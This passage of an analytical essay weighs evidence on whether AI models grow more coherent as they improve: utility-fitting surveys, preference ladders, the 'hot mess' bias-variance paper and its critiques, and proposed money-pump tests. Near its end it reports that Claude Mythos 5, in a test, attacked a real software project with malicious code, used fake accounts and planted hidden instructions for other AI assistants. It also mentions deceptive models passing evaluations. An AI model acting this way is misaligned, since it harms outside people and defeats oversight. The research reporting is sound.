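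Stronger models' utilities also became more alike, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect the cause is the large overlap in their training text. They add that this convergence matters more than an ordinary bias, because a structured set of utilities can guide behavior. Their point about safety is fair, since a copied preference can do as much damage as any other, but copying doesn't support the argument that optimization removes incoherence. Imitation should make models about as consistent as the people they imitate, who still fail on the Allais gambles. To distinguish imitation from optimization, we would need to see models become clearly more consistent than people.

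### Wording, order and conduct

Survey answers can depend on how a question is worded. The team tested this on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing them and changing the option labels. The fitted utilities stayed very similar, so wording probably doesn't explain the results for those two models.

The order of the options mattered more. Given a choice between a car and $3,000, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. When the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, it always picked the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it always picked the car. They concluded that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A", and they counted such cases as 50–50. This made the utilities fit much better for many models. The NeurIPS version adds that order effects are harmless as long as the averaged choices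 fit a utility function well.

This is good evidence that the choices aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't establish indifference. As Thornley's example of the egg and the wedding album showed, an indifferent chooser should switch for one extra dollar. GPT-4o switched after changes of thousands of dollars, so it may have had a preferential gap between the car and the cash, which would violate completeness.

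A more serious limitation is that a survey records only what a model says it would prefer. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet according to the paper it may deny this ranking when asked directly. The free-form questions come a little closer to testing behavior, but they are still hypothetical. One asked which painting the model would save from a fire at a Boston museum. On such questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

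*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether such utilities also predict models' behavior. It first repeated the fitting method, and all 28 sets of utilities predicted more than 85% of held-out choices, so that part of the original result holds up well. The experimenters then told models that they were in a competition and that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if their entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in some cases and low in others. The paper reports a gap between the utilities and the models' behavior. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes a similar experiment by Zhou and Ackerman, who found no reliable effect on performance. It also describes a study by Yamin and colleagues in which models' actual choices were only moderately coherent.

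Training may explain the missing incentive effect. Developers train models to do their best on every task, so a model may work equally hard for any prize, even if it prefers some prizes to others. But if a model's preferences affect only its survey answers, they are of little use for predicting what it will do with power.

### Seven steps from worse to better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements from the same survey and asked whether the preferences extend to new cases. If you prefer a bicycle to a mediocre generator, improving the generator may change your mind, but it should never make you like the generator less.

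They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each statement, making a ladder of seven steps. They kept 100 ladders after people and another model checked them. Each model then chose between every step and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 curves per model, one for each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement, showing how often the model chose the ladder statement as that statement improved. A curve passed if it never went down.

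On average, only 59.5% of the curves passed. The models chose the better of two steps on the same ladder about 97% of the time, but they didn't apply that ranking reliably when they compared the steps with something else. The table gives the share of curves that passed for the six models tested both with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate work before answering).

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
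|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Consistency does not clearly rise with capability. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini in both modes, and the far weaker Llama 3.1 8B passed on 60.0% of its curves without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output, may make the small model more consistent. This is a guess, because GPT-5.4 is the only family they tested at several sizes.

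The results conflict less with *Utility Engineering* than they seem to, because the ladder test is much stricter. A model fails if it chooses the fourth step in 10 of 20 comparisons and the fifth in 9, even though that drop is too small for anyone to exploit with a money pump. A drop produces circular preferences only if the model goes from usually choosing the ladder statement to usually rejecting it. So a model can have very few circular preferences and still fail on many ladders.

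The test is also too lenient, because a model that doesn't respond to the improvements at all produces a flat curve, which passes. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curve was nearly flat, and when it used reasoning, only 58% of its curves showed a statistically reliable trend. Some of its apparent consistency may come from not responding to the improvements.

Reasoning helped five of the six models, and it helped most where the score was lowest. That fits Yudkowsky's view that real systems are inconsistent partly because they have limited time to think. A defender could count reasoning as a form of capability, in which case the GPT-5.4 results partly support the endpoint reading. But reasoning made GLM-4.5 worse, and it made little difference on some subjects. On ladders about personal freedom, models without reasoning averaged 38% and models with it averaged 39%, compared with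 68% and 89% on ladders about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues think models may be reproducing real disagreements in human writing. That is plausible, but the comparison uses only three ladders about personal freedom and four about life and species.

### One ranking or several

Mazeika and colleagues treat the remaining circular choices as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) argues that many models have several consistent rankings and draw on different ones for different answers. Such a model would resemble Alice, Bob and Carol's board.

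Researchers asked seven open models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes and the potential victims of a runaway car. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete to save a male executive, and the executive to save an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman to save the athlete. Inconsistencies remained in every model even when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

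Their statistical test assumes that the noise is equally large for every outcome. Under that assumption, a model that usually prefers a horse to a kayak and a kayak to a storage account should choose the horse over the storage account at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The formula in *Utility Engineering* lets the noise differ between outcomes, so a model that fits it can break this pattern. If the horse has an average utility of 2 and a variance of 8.5, and the other two keep their earlier numbers, the model chooses the horse over the kayak 63% of the time and the kayak over the storage account 84% of the time, but the horse over the storage account only 75% of the time. A model can therefore fail the test and still have a single ranking with unequal noise. Majority choices that go in a circle, as with the athlete, do count against such a ranking if they are too common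 to be due to chance, because the formula always favors the outcome with the higher average.

When Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of rankings, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five for the car dilemmas. Gemma 4 31B needed one for the dilemmas and about three for the jokes, while the smaller, older Gemma 3 12B needed about two for the dilemmas and one for the jokes. These results show no simple trend with capability either, and all seven models are far smaller than the best systems of 2026. A model with several rankings might also keep to one of them throughout a conversation, which would make it coherent within each conversation but not across them.

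### Drifting over long sessions

Evidence suggests that models change even within one conversation. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which a model's persona, the character it presents, drifts over a long dialogue or a long stretch of work. One, by Ding and colleagues, is a benchmark for drift in coding sessions. Another, by Lu and colleagues, found that models comply more readily with harmful requests the further they are from their usual persona.

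Mazeika and colleagues had found much more stability. They placed increasing amounts of software-engineering material before their questions, and the utilities of the seven outcomes they tracked barely changed. Both findings could be right. Reading a technical log before answering a question is very different from working through hours of setbacks, and a model's manner might change completely without changing its preference for a kayak over a storage account. Researchers could test this by repeating the survey at intervals during a real working session.

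Drift matters most for the idea that a coherent system holds one goal in every situation. Jhaveri and colleagues expect longer tasks to favor models that respond to setbacks in a stable way, much as Soares expected long projects to require wanting. If so, personas should become steadier as time horizons grow. Jhaveri and colleagues also expect developers to stabilize personas deliberately, which would make any increase in steadiness hard to interpret.

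### When developers train for consistency

Researchers already train models to keep a steady character and to respond the same way to prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that their ladders could provide a reward signal for training models to be more coherent. If next year's models are both more capable and more consistent, the consistency may come from this kind of training, especially if the companies with the most capable models also do the most of it.

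The same problem affects the original trend. *Utility Engineering* tested chat models, which developers had already trained to be good assistants, and the stronger models may have had more or better assistant training. The ladder study included one model without this training, the base version of GLM-4.5. Only 10.1% of its curves passed, against 79.5% for the finished model with reasoning off. This suggests that the later training matters a great deal. However, the researchers scored the base model from the probabilities it gave to each answer, which let them detect dips too small to show up in 20 replies. Its curves were close to steadily rising, about as close as the finished model's.

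Whether deliberate training for consistency supports the endpoint reading depends on the version of the claim. Grace listed developers' preference for less wasteful systems as one route to coherence, and training for consistency is a direct way to act on that preference. The result therefore supports the prediction that powerful AI will end up coherent by whatever route. It supports the claim that capability itself brings coherence only if the consistency also appears where nobody trained for it, or grows with size when the later training stays the same.

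### What a trend could refute

A rise in consistency like the one in *Utility Engineering* counts against the view that consistency has nothing to do with capability. But it gives little reason to prefer the endpoint reading to imitation, since both predict a rise at least up to the human level. It also doesn't show where the rise ends. The strongest models in the study already scored close to 90% on MMLU, so the exam can measure little further gain in capability.

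A flat or falling trend would count against the view that coherence grows steadily with capability. The results where GPT-5.4 did worse than Mini are a small piece of evidence of this kind. The same pattern in several model families, with similar training at each size, would be much stronger evidence. Such a trend would not count against the view that coherence appears suddenly at some higher level of capability. But that view gives no reason to expect a gradual rise below that level, so the gradual rise that Mazeika and colleagues found gives it little support.

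All of these trends concern preferences. A model could rank options with perfect consistency and still fail at a hard task in a different way on each attempt.

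## Whether more capable models fail in more random ways

In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein proposed the *hot mess theory of intelligence*, which holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherently it tends to behave, and predicted that erratic failures would become more typical as systems got smarter. If this is right, the endpoint reading has the trend backwards. Sohl-Dickstein's main example was people, who are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet and constantly sabotage their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein also argued more generally that making a system pursue only one goal is a very strict constraint, which should be harder to satisfy in smarter systems because they are more complicated.

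### Ranking sixty creatures, companies and models

To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all the entries by intelligence, and a separate group of six ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein shuffled the entries for each person and didn't tell anyone the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organizations and AI models alike, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, reprinted these results in 2026 alongside their own experiments.

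The people ranking coherence disagreed widely with one another, probably because the question combined several of the senses of "coherent" described earlier. The pattern also has more mundane possible explanations. One commenter pointed out that an organization can become well known by being smart or by being well organized, so the two qualities could seem opposed among well-known organizations even if they are unrelated in general. Another suggested that smarter things act in a wider range of situations than something like an amoeba, which has few opportunities to be inconsistent, so observers see them do more varied things and call that incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein similarly worried that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and only look less so because people understand fewer of their actions.

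The survey is therefore better evidence about how people use the word "intelligence" than about intelligence itself, and Sohl-Dickstein presented it as a pilot study. In the same essay, he conceded that incoherence might not make a system weak. He suggested that a system's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. To use invented numbers, a system with an ability of 100 that applies 30% of it coherently has an effective ability of 30, while one with an ability of 10 that applies 80% has an effective ability of 8. One commenter replied that developers train for effective ability and customers pay for it, so the classic arguments about AI risk still work if "intelligence" means effective ability.

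### Splitting error into bias and variance

The 2026 paper replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele and colleagues gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that always chooses the same wrong option has only bias. The share of the error that comes from scatter is what this section calls error-incoherence:

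error-incoherence = variance / error

It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The formula is easiest to understand for a software test that a program either passes or fails. If a model's programs pass a test in a fraction p of attempts, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is p. Over many tests, it is roughly the chance that the model would pass a test it has just failed if it tried again.

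This ratio is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when total error falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10. Its error is 0.40 and its error-incoherence is 0.25. A larger model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.06, so its error is 0.08 and its error-incoherence is 0.75. The larger model is more accurate and its answers vary less, but its error-incoherence is three times as high because squared bias fell by a larger proportion than variance did.

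In the summer of 2025 the team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several models from the open Qwen3 family, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. The tasks were:

- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 5,700 questions from MMLU, the exam that Mazeika and colleagues used to measure capability
- SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the result
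- questions about a model's own attitudes, for example toward its survival or toward changes in its training

The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at every question. For the two exams, they put ten sets of sample questions in the prompt and took three answers to each question with each set, so the variance reflects differences between prompts as well as chance.

### Longer reasoning, less repeatable mistakes

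The firmest result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning before an answer. The researchers sorted questions by average reasoning length and found this trend for every model and type of task. In one extreme case, chosen for having some of the highest variance in the data, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. Forced guessing doesn't explain the trend on the exams, because the team also let the frontier models give a probability for each option and got similar results.

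Some readers thought the result was trivial because models make more slips on harder problems, but a hard problem could just as well lead a model into the same misconception every time. The researchers also compared attempts at the same question, separating those with more reasoning than usual from those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the group with more reasoning. On SWE-bench, they found the same difference between attempts with many actions and those with few.

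*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) offers a different explanation for the exam results. A short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two of the options, while a long one could justify any of them. The scatter would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that longer reasoning doesn't by itself make errors more incoherent. When they raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model that happens to get confused reasons for longer and also gives a less predictable answer, whereas a model with a larger budget has more chance to catch its mistakes. The team suspected that better error correction caused the drop but couldn't confirm it.

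### Larger models on easy and hard questions

The effect of model size bears more directly on the endpoint reading, but the results are mixed. The team sorted the exam questions into groups of increasing difficulty, based on the length of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's reasoning. Larger models were more accurate in every group. As model size increased, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions and so made up more of the remaining error.

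| Setting | Error-incoherence as models got larger |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, easy MMLU questions | Fell |
| Qwen3, hardest MMLU questions | Stayed flat or rose, with a lot of noise |
| Gemma 3, hardest MMLU questions | Rose slightly |
| Llama 3, hardest MMLU questions | Did not rise |
| Small models trained to imitate an optimizer | Rose |

The formula itself may explain why easy and hard questions give different results. If a small model always fails a hard software test and a larger one passes it 40% of the time, error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.4 only because the larger model sometimes succeeds. Suppose there are also ten easier tests, and the small model passes each of the first nine 80% of the time but always fails the tenth. If a larger model passes each of the nine 98% of the time but still always fails the tenth, error-incoherence falls from about 0.51 to 0.15, because most of the remaining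 error comes from the test it always fails.

On this explanation, mistakes are most erratic on tasks that a model has only partly mastered. As models improve, their errors on today's hard questions should start to resemble their errors on easy ones. But people will also give better models harder work, so the models may always fail erratically on some tasks. That would make unpredictable accidents likely for a long time, but it wouldn't imply that the models were getting worse at pursuing goals.

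For the last row of the table, Hägele and colleagues trained small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was a stretched bowl in four dimensions, and the training data came from 20,000 runs of 4,096 steps each. The researchers then started each model from 4,096 different points and let it take 2,048 steps on its own. Larger models ended up closer to the bottom, but bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

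This result is interesting, but the setup is very different from a language model with goals. The models always took their most likely step, so the variance came from different starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same task. The smallest models had low variance because they lost the path and got stuck.

Variance is also the easier part of the error to remove. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups. As expected from statistics, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging six answers would cut the variance of the larger model in the earlier example from 0.06 to 0.01, and its error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.33. This helps the argument that capable systems will remove visible waste, because a system can use extra computation to become more consistent. However,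 averaging only works when a system can try again, and they point out that many real-world actions are irreversible.

### Newer models that repeat their mistakes

Studies of later models found that many errors were far from random. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, gave models two versions of the documents for every question. A Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong if it had gotten the first wrong, and GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors came from false beliefs rather than chance.

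That conclusion is too strong, because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model errs at random, failing a tenth of the questions half the time and the rest 2% of the time. It would then be about eight times as likely to get the second version of a question wrong after getting the first wrong as after getting the first right, even though it has no false beliefs. After a first error, it would still get the second version right 63% of the time.

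*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) has better evidence, because it compares the wrong answers. Researchers asked models to follow tangled paths in an image and report a sequence of eight colors, and ran each model three times on 300 images. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Chance could hardly produce this much agreement, because there are so many possible sequences. For GPT-5.4 the figure was 46.5%, so its two wrong answers differed in more than half of these cases.

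These findings don't contradict the 2026 paper, which doesn't claim that all errors are random. They show that the mix of random and non-random errors depends heavily on the task, so a trend on science exams may not hold for tasks involving mortgages or pictures.

Whether agents succeed consistently is a separate question, and arguably a more important one for the endpoint reading. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents able to solve a task often failed to solve it again, and that the newest models were not reliably more consistent across both of its benchmarks. Such inconsistency is easy to overlook, because an agent that succeeds in 80% of attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries but will succeed in all five only 33% of the time.

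The same study found that agents chose similar kinds of action across runs but varied the order. This variation is not a sign of incoherence, because a system that wants something in Soares's sense may pursue it in a different way each time.

### The argument over the word "incoherence"

The sharpest criticism of the 2026 paper is in RobertM's LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). RobertM objects that the team named a technical quantity after a familiar trait, incoherence, and then drew conclusions about the trait. By this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly "incoherent" even though it hardly ever makes a mistake, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly "coherent".

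Another commenter added that randomness is sometimes the best strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose opponent can exploit any pattern should choose at random, so that player's choices will vary a great deal. This objection is a good reason not to treat error-incoherence as a general measure of irrationality, but it matters less for exam questions, which have one right answer.

RobertM also thought the paper emphasized its results on model size selectively. Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly in the hardest group, and the rises for Qwen3 looked like noise. Among the small optimizers, a model that misses the target because it lacks skill is very different from one that optimizes for a different target, although both have high bias. RobertM concluded that almost nothing about superintelligence followed from the results.

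A member of the team agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team then revised the paper's accompanying blog post. It had originally said that scale "doesn't imply supercoherence", but Hägele and colleagues now say only that larger models don't reliably make less incoherent errors, and that the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence is inconsistent. They still think future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for, but they now call their results "a piece of evidence" for this. Their example of such an accident is a nuclear plant meltdown that happens because the AI meant to run the plant but got distracted by French poetry.

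Sohl-Dickstein defended the research but apologized for the blog post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper. Three settings compared systems of different intelligence. Smarter systems were clearly more incoherent in two of them, the opinion survey and the tiny optimizers. Results were mixed in the third, the only one that measured actual language models, which makes the two-out-of-three count less impressive.

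The rest of the defense is stronger. Sohl-Dickstein argued that modern AI rests on the discovery that trends in small models often continue in much larger ones, so measured trends should predict the behavior of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. It would also be good news if a model's errors were tiny and nearly all variance, because any goal it pursued that nobody had trained into it probably wouldn't last long or appear in other copies of the model.

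The two sides also disagreed about how hard it is to build a system that consistently pursues a goal. Hägele and colleagues argue that optimizers are a vanishingly small fraction of all systems whose state changes over time, so nobody should expect an AI to be one without considerable effort. RobertM quoted a reply from Claude Opus 4.5 that systems able to write grammatical English are also vanishingly rare, and that training searches for useful behavior instead of picking systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said that was the point, since every useful property takes work. AI companies work hard to reduce errors overall, but in his view they make no meaningful effort to control whether the remaining errors are consistent.

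That last claim seems right about what companies aim for. But companies also want agents that can finish long projects, and trying to build them should reduce variance, even if nobody is trying to change variance's share of the error.

### Confusion or the wrong goal

David Johnston, who commented on the critique, gave the best reason to care about the ratio. A central worry in the older writing is that *capabilities generalize further than alignment*. As a model improves, it gains a general ability to achieve goals, but training only loosely determines which goals it pursues. In an unfamiliar situation, it would competently pursue the wrong goal. Johnston expected its failures to be consistent, because it would keep finding the best way to reach that same goal.

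A video game provides a small example of capabilities generalizing further than alignment. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still ran to the right. If capabilities do not generalize further than alignment, a model in an unfamiliar situation is more likely to act incoherently, and its errors could be almost anything.

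Johnston also considered a model that chooses a new goal at random and then pursues it competently. This seemed unstable to him because a model that forgets what it was doing yesterday may choose a different goal today, and would then get little done despite its abilities. High variance with low bias is therefore some evidence against the older worry, though Johnston thought a fair summary of the paper would call its evidence extremely weak.

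The argument is reasonable, but the experiments barely test it. On nearly all of the tasks, the researchers measured what training had rewarded, such as right answers and working programs, so a model with a different goal would have had little occasion to show it. One reply to Johnston was that a deceptive model could look incoherent but friendly while people were measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein had argued that deception fits the framework, because a deceptive model consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want. This is true once the model acts on its goal, but that bias would not show up in a test it chose to pass.

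Hägele and colleagues describe a case in which capable models would fail consistently. If developers reward the wrong thing, a better model will achieve it more reliably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a badly chosen target adds a squared bias of 0.05 at every level of ability, and that variance falls from 0.10 to 0.005 as the model improves. Error-incoherence then falls from 0.67 to 0.09. The team worries that such errors would come to dominate, so they recommend more research on badly chosen rewards. Their reasoning therefore allows for highly capable systems that consistently pursue a goal their developers didn't intend, as long as training gave them that goal.

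### Results that would have embarrassed each side

In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein opened the hot mess theory to refutation by saying that it would be a warning sign if intelligence and coherence began to rise together. Error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions, which is already a problem for a theory that predicts less coherence with more intelligence. A fall on questions of every difficulty would have been a serious problem. The paper's more cautious conclusion, that size alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence, is much harder to refute because it could be consistent with almost any result short of a steady fall toward zero.

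These experiments were a weaker test of the view that AI will become coherent. People who hold that view argue that optimization removes waste, and a model can waste less overall while a larger share of its remaining errors is erratic. An increase in variance itself as models improved would have counted against them, but variance shrank, though only slowly on the hardest questions. The finding that newer agents don't reliably get better at repeating their successes is harder to reconcile with a gradual rise in coherence. Someone who expects coherence to arrive suddenly at a higher level of capability can accept both results.

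RobertM's side of the argument made no prediction about the ratio, so it had little risk of being proved wrong. One participant in the discussion expected both bias and variance to fall as models get more powerful, but had no confident opinion about which would fall faster.

Another commenter went further and said that no result about existing models would change their mind. In their view, larger language models might become coherent by themselves, or only with further training, or only inside a program that directs them, or the first coherent AI might have a completely different design. The commenter was sure only that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have to cooperate on long, complicated goals to get anything useful done. That is probably true, but it makes coherence a condition of success, so AIs that failed to cooperate would count as not yet capable enough.

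## What observations would count against the claim

A defender can say "not yet capable enough" after any failure, but some failures would make that reply much harder to believe. Critics have proposed a few, and others follow from Yudkowsky's own argument. Defenders could find an excuse for each, so a tester has to design the experiment to rule those excuses out.

### Long projects without a lasting goal

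If success at long projects goes together with wanting, as Soares claimed, we should not find agents that finish such projects but carry no goal from one situation to the next. In the comments on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, one reader predicted that AI would do just that. It would write books with foreshadowing, for example, without any general goal-directedness. The reader then made two forecasts with numbers:

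- There was a 70% chance that by December 1, 2025 AI could write novels that win at least half of their blind comparisons with a random novel from a typical American bookstore. The judges could be people, or language models that agree with people at least 70% of the time on similar tasks.
- If that happened, there was an 85% chance that AI "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it.

Together, these probabilities imply about a 60% chance (0.7 × 0.85) that both predictions would come true. The reader also predicted that on the same date someone would be offering a new defense of MIRI's views and a range of people still wouldn't have changed their minds.

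The deadline passed a year ago, but neither forecast seems to have a published resolution. Someone could still settle the one about novels by running the contest with models from 2025. The one about tools is harder to settle because nobody defined "tool-like", and the forecaster admitted not knowing how to define it in a way Soares would accept. One commenter objected that this was exactly what people disagreed about. Another thought a definition would need substantial scientific progress, and compared the difference between tools and agents to that between living and non-living matter.

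The forecaster answered by asking what Soares was looking at when he judged that GPT did not want things. This is a good question, because if people can't recognize wanting well enough to bet on it, Soares could not have known that the models of 2023 lacked it, and he had nothing to explain. The forecaster suggested polling randomly chosen AI researchers on how much a system seems to want things, and leaving unclear cases unresolved. A poll is crude, but it would have been enough to settle a bet.

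Novels are a poor test. Christiano pointed out that an author can decide what will happen, write it down, and then plant hints. A model that works from such notes doesn't need much persistence.

Another commenter described a better counterexample. Suppose an AI works toward an objective that is six months away, but a person reviews each hour of its work and rates how useful it looks. Training on these ratings might produce a system whose only goal is a good rating for the current hour. If that system finished long projects as well as one trained on final results, such projects would not require long-lasting goals. The commenter accepted that the system trained on hourly ratings might perform much worse, and considered the question open. Developers could test this by training both kinds of system and comparing them.

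Defenders of the claim can explain away an agent that seems to have no lasting goal. They can say, as Kokotajlo does, that an agent that wants whatever its prompt specifies still wants something. They can also say that its temporary goals serve a permanent one. One commenter compared many human wants to an apple-pie business, which opens when pies are profitable and closes without a struggle when they aren't. The reply was that the owner probably wanted money or status all along.

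To rule out these replies, a tester could look for goals outside the assigned work. The tester might give the agent 20 unrelated projects, each with a few small choices that don't affect the assignment, such as whether to save the client money or whether to leave a copy of itself running. The tester would estimate the agent's utilities from its choices in ten projects and use them to predict its choices in the other ten. If the predictions were no better than chance, the agent would have no goal about money or its own survival that held across projects. Defenders of the claim might reply that the agent had some other goal, so they should choose the side issues before the test begins.

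### A money pump that survives training

Researchers can run a money pump test without defining "wanting." According to Yudkowsky's argument, a highly capable agent should not stay open to a known, costly money pump after developers have trained it to avoid the loss. If the agent still pays despite its training, its programmers' chance to correct it, and its own experience of losing money, the argument has failed in the situation where it should be strongest.

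The training also removes one of Bales's reasons for doubt, because someone actually runs the money pump in this case. But defenders of the claim would have other excuses.

| Excuse | How a tester could rule it out |
|---|---|
| The training was too weak | Use the same amount of training on another wasteful habit, such as buying information the agent already has, and check that this habit disappears |
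| The agent doesn't value the money | Let it spend what is left on its own project, and check that it refuses to pay for nothing |
| The loss is too small to be worth fixing | Make each full circle cost a tenth of the agent's budget |
| The agent didn't notice the circle | Ask it to list the trades and their total cost before it decides |
| The agent was playing along with the tester | Put the trades inside ordinary work, where nothing suggests a puzzle |

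People show circular preferences most readily when the circle is hidden among other questions, so a hidden circle is a harder test than an open one. An agent would be behaving as Yudkowsky expects if it fell for a hidden circle once, saw its balance and stopped, but not if it explained the loss correctly and then paid again.

I expect capable models to pass if the test uses the same circle they trained on, since developers can usually train away one specific habit. A pass would therefore mean little, although a failure would be striking. A more informative test would train the agent on circles of taxi rides and then offer it circles of software licenses. If it failed only on the licenses, the training might have been too narrow, so both sides should approve the training exercises beforehand.

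### Training that misses one kind of mistake

One of Yudkowsky's own exceptions is training that produces an advanced agent but is certain to overlook some kind of incoherence, which the agent then tolerates. Suppose developers score each of a language model's conversations separately, and three customers in three conversations each sell the model one leg of a circular trade. Every trade looks good within its own conversation, so the scores never fall, even though the company running the model loses money on every round. More training of this kind would make the model better at individual conversations but wouldn't stop it from trading in a circle.

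Training by imitation could similarly leave some inconsistencies uncorrected, because a network trained only to predict what people write will predict less accurately if it is more consistent about the Allais gambles than people are.

In the case of the three customers, a defender of the claim can reply that the company's accountants would notice the loss and the developers would then train on the totals. The model might also correct itself. A tester could check whether it would by showing it the accounts from all three conversations and letting it edit its standing instructions. If it wrote a rule that stopped the losses, the loophole would be closed in that case. If it understood the accounts and changed nothing, it would be tolerating the incoherence.

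One example would not refute Yudkowsky, but if the usual way of making capable AI had such a blind spot, his prediction about what happens by default would be wrong for the systems people build.

A related experiment could measure the strength of the pressure toward coherence. According to Arbital, it might be possible to build an incoherent advanced agent, perhaps for safety, but it would be difficult because both the training and the agent would tend to remove the incoherence. Researchers could plant a circular preference in a model, continue with general training that never mentions it, and test for it at intervals. On Yudkowsky's view, the preference should fade as the training teaches the model not to be wasteful. If it lasted while the model became far more capable, the pressure would be much less general than he supposed.

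Yudkowsky acknowledges that the argument also has an unstated last step, the assumption that people should treat an agent as coherent once it has no damaging violations that humans can see. He knew of no relevant case where this would fail. Thornley's agent, which avoids sure losses but has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, may be such a case. A capable AI that behaved this way would have no visible faults, but no utility function would describe it.

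### Mythos 5 attacks a real project

Some observers might call a model incoherent if it does something that it says is wrong when asked about it. The best-documented case comes from a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

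In the worst run, the AI attempted a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people use. It submitted the code to a real project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) reported that the attack caused no real-world harm.

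In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run in a simulation with no internet access. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its code, removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Some copies of Mythos 5 continued the task from the edited summary. The researchers asked other copies directly whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

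With about four clarifications, the copies answering questions said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, the copies doing the task still went ahead with the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. They counted preparing an attack as going ahead, even if the model did not finish it.

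Six of the seven models tested, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, and three other models did so in 0% to 13% (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

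Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it did not.

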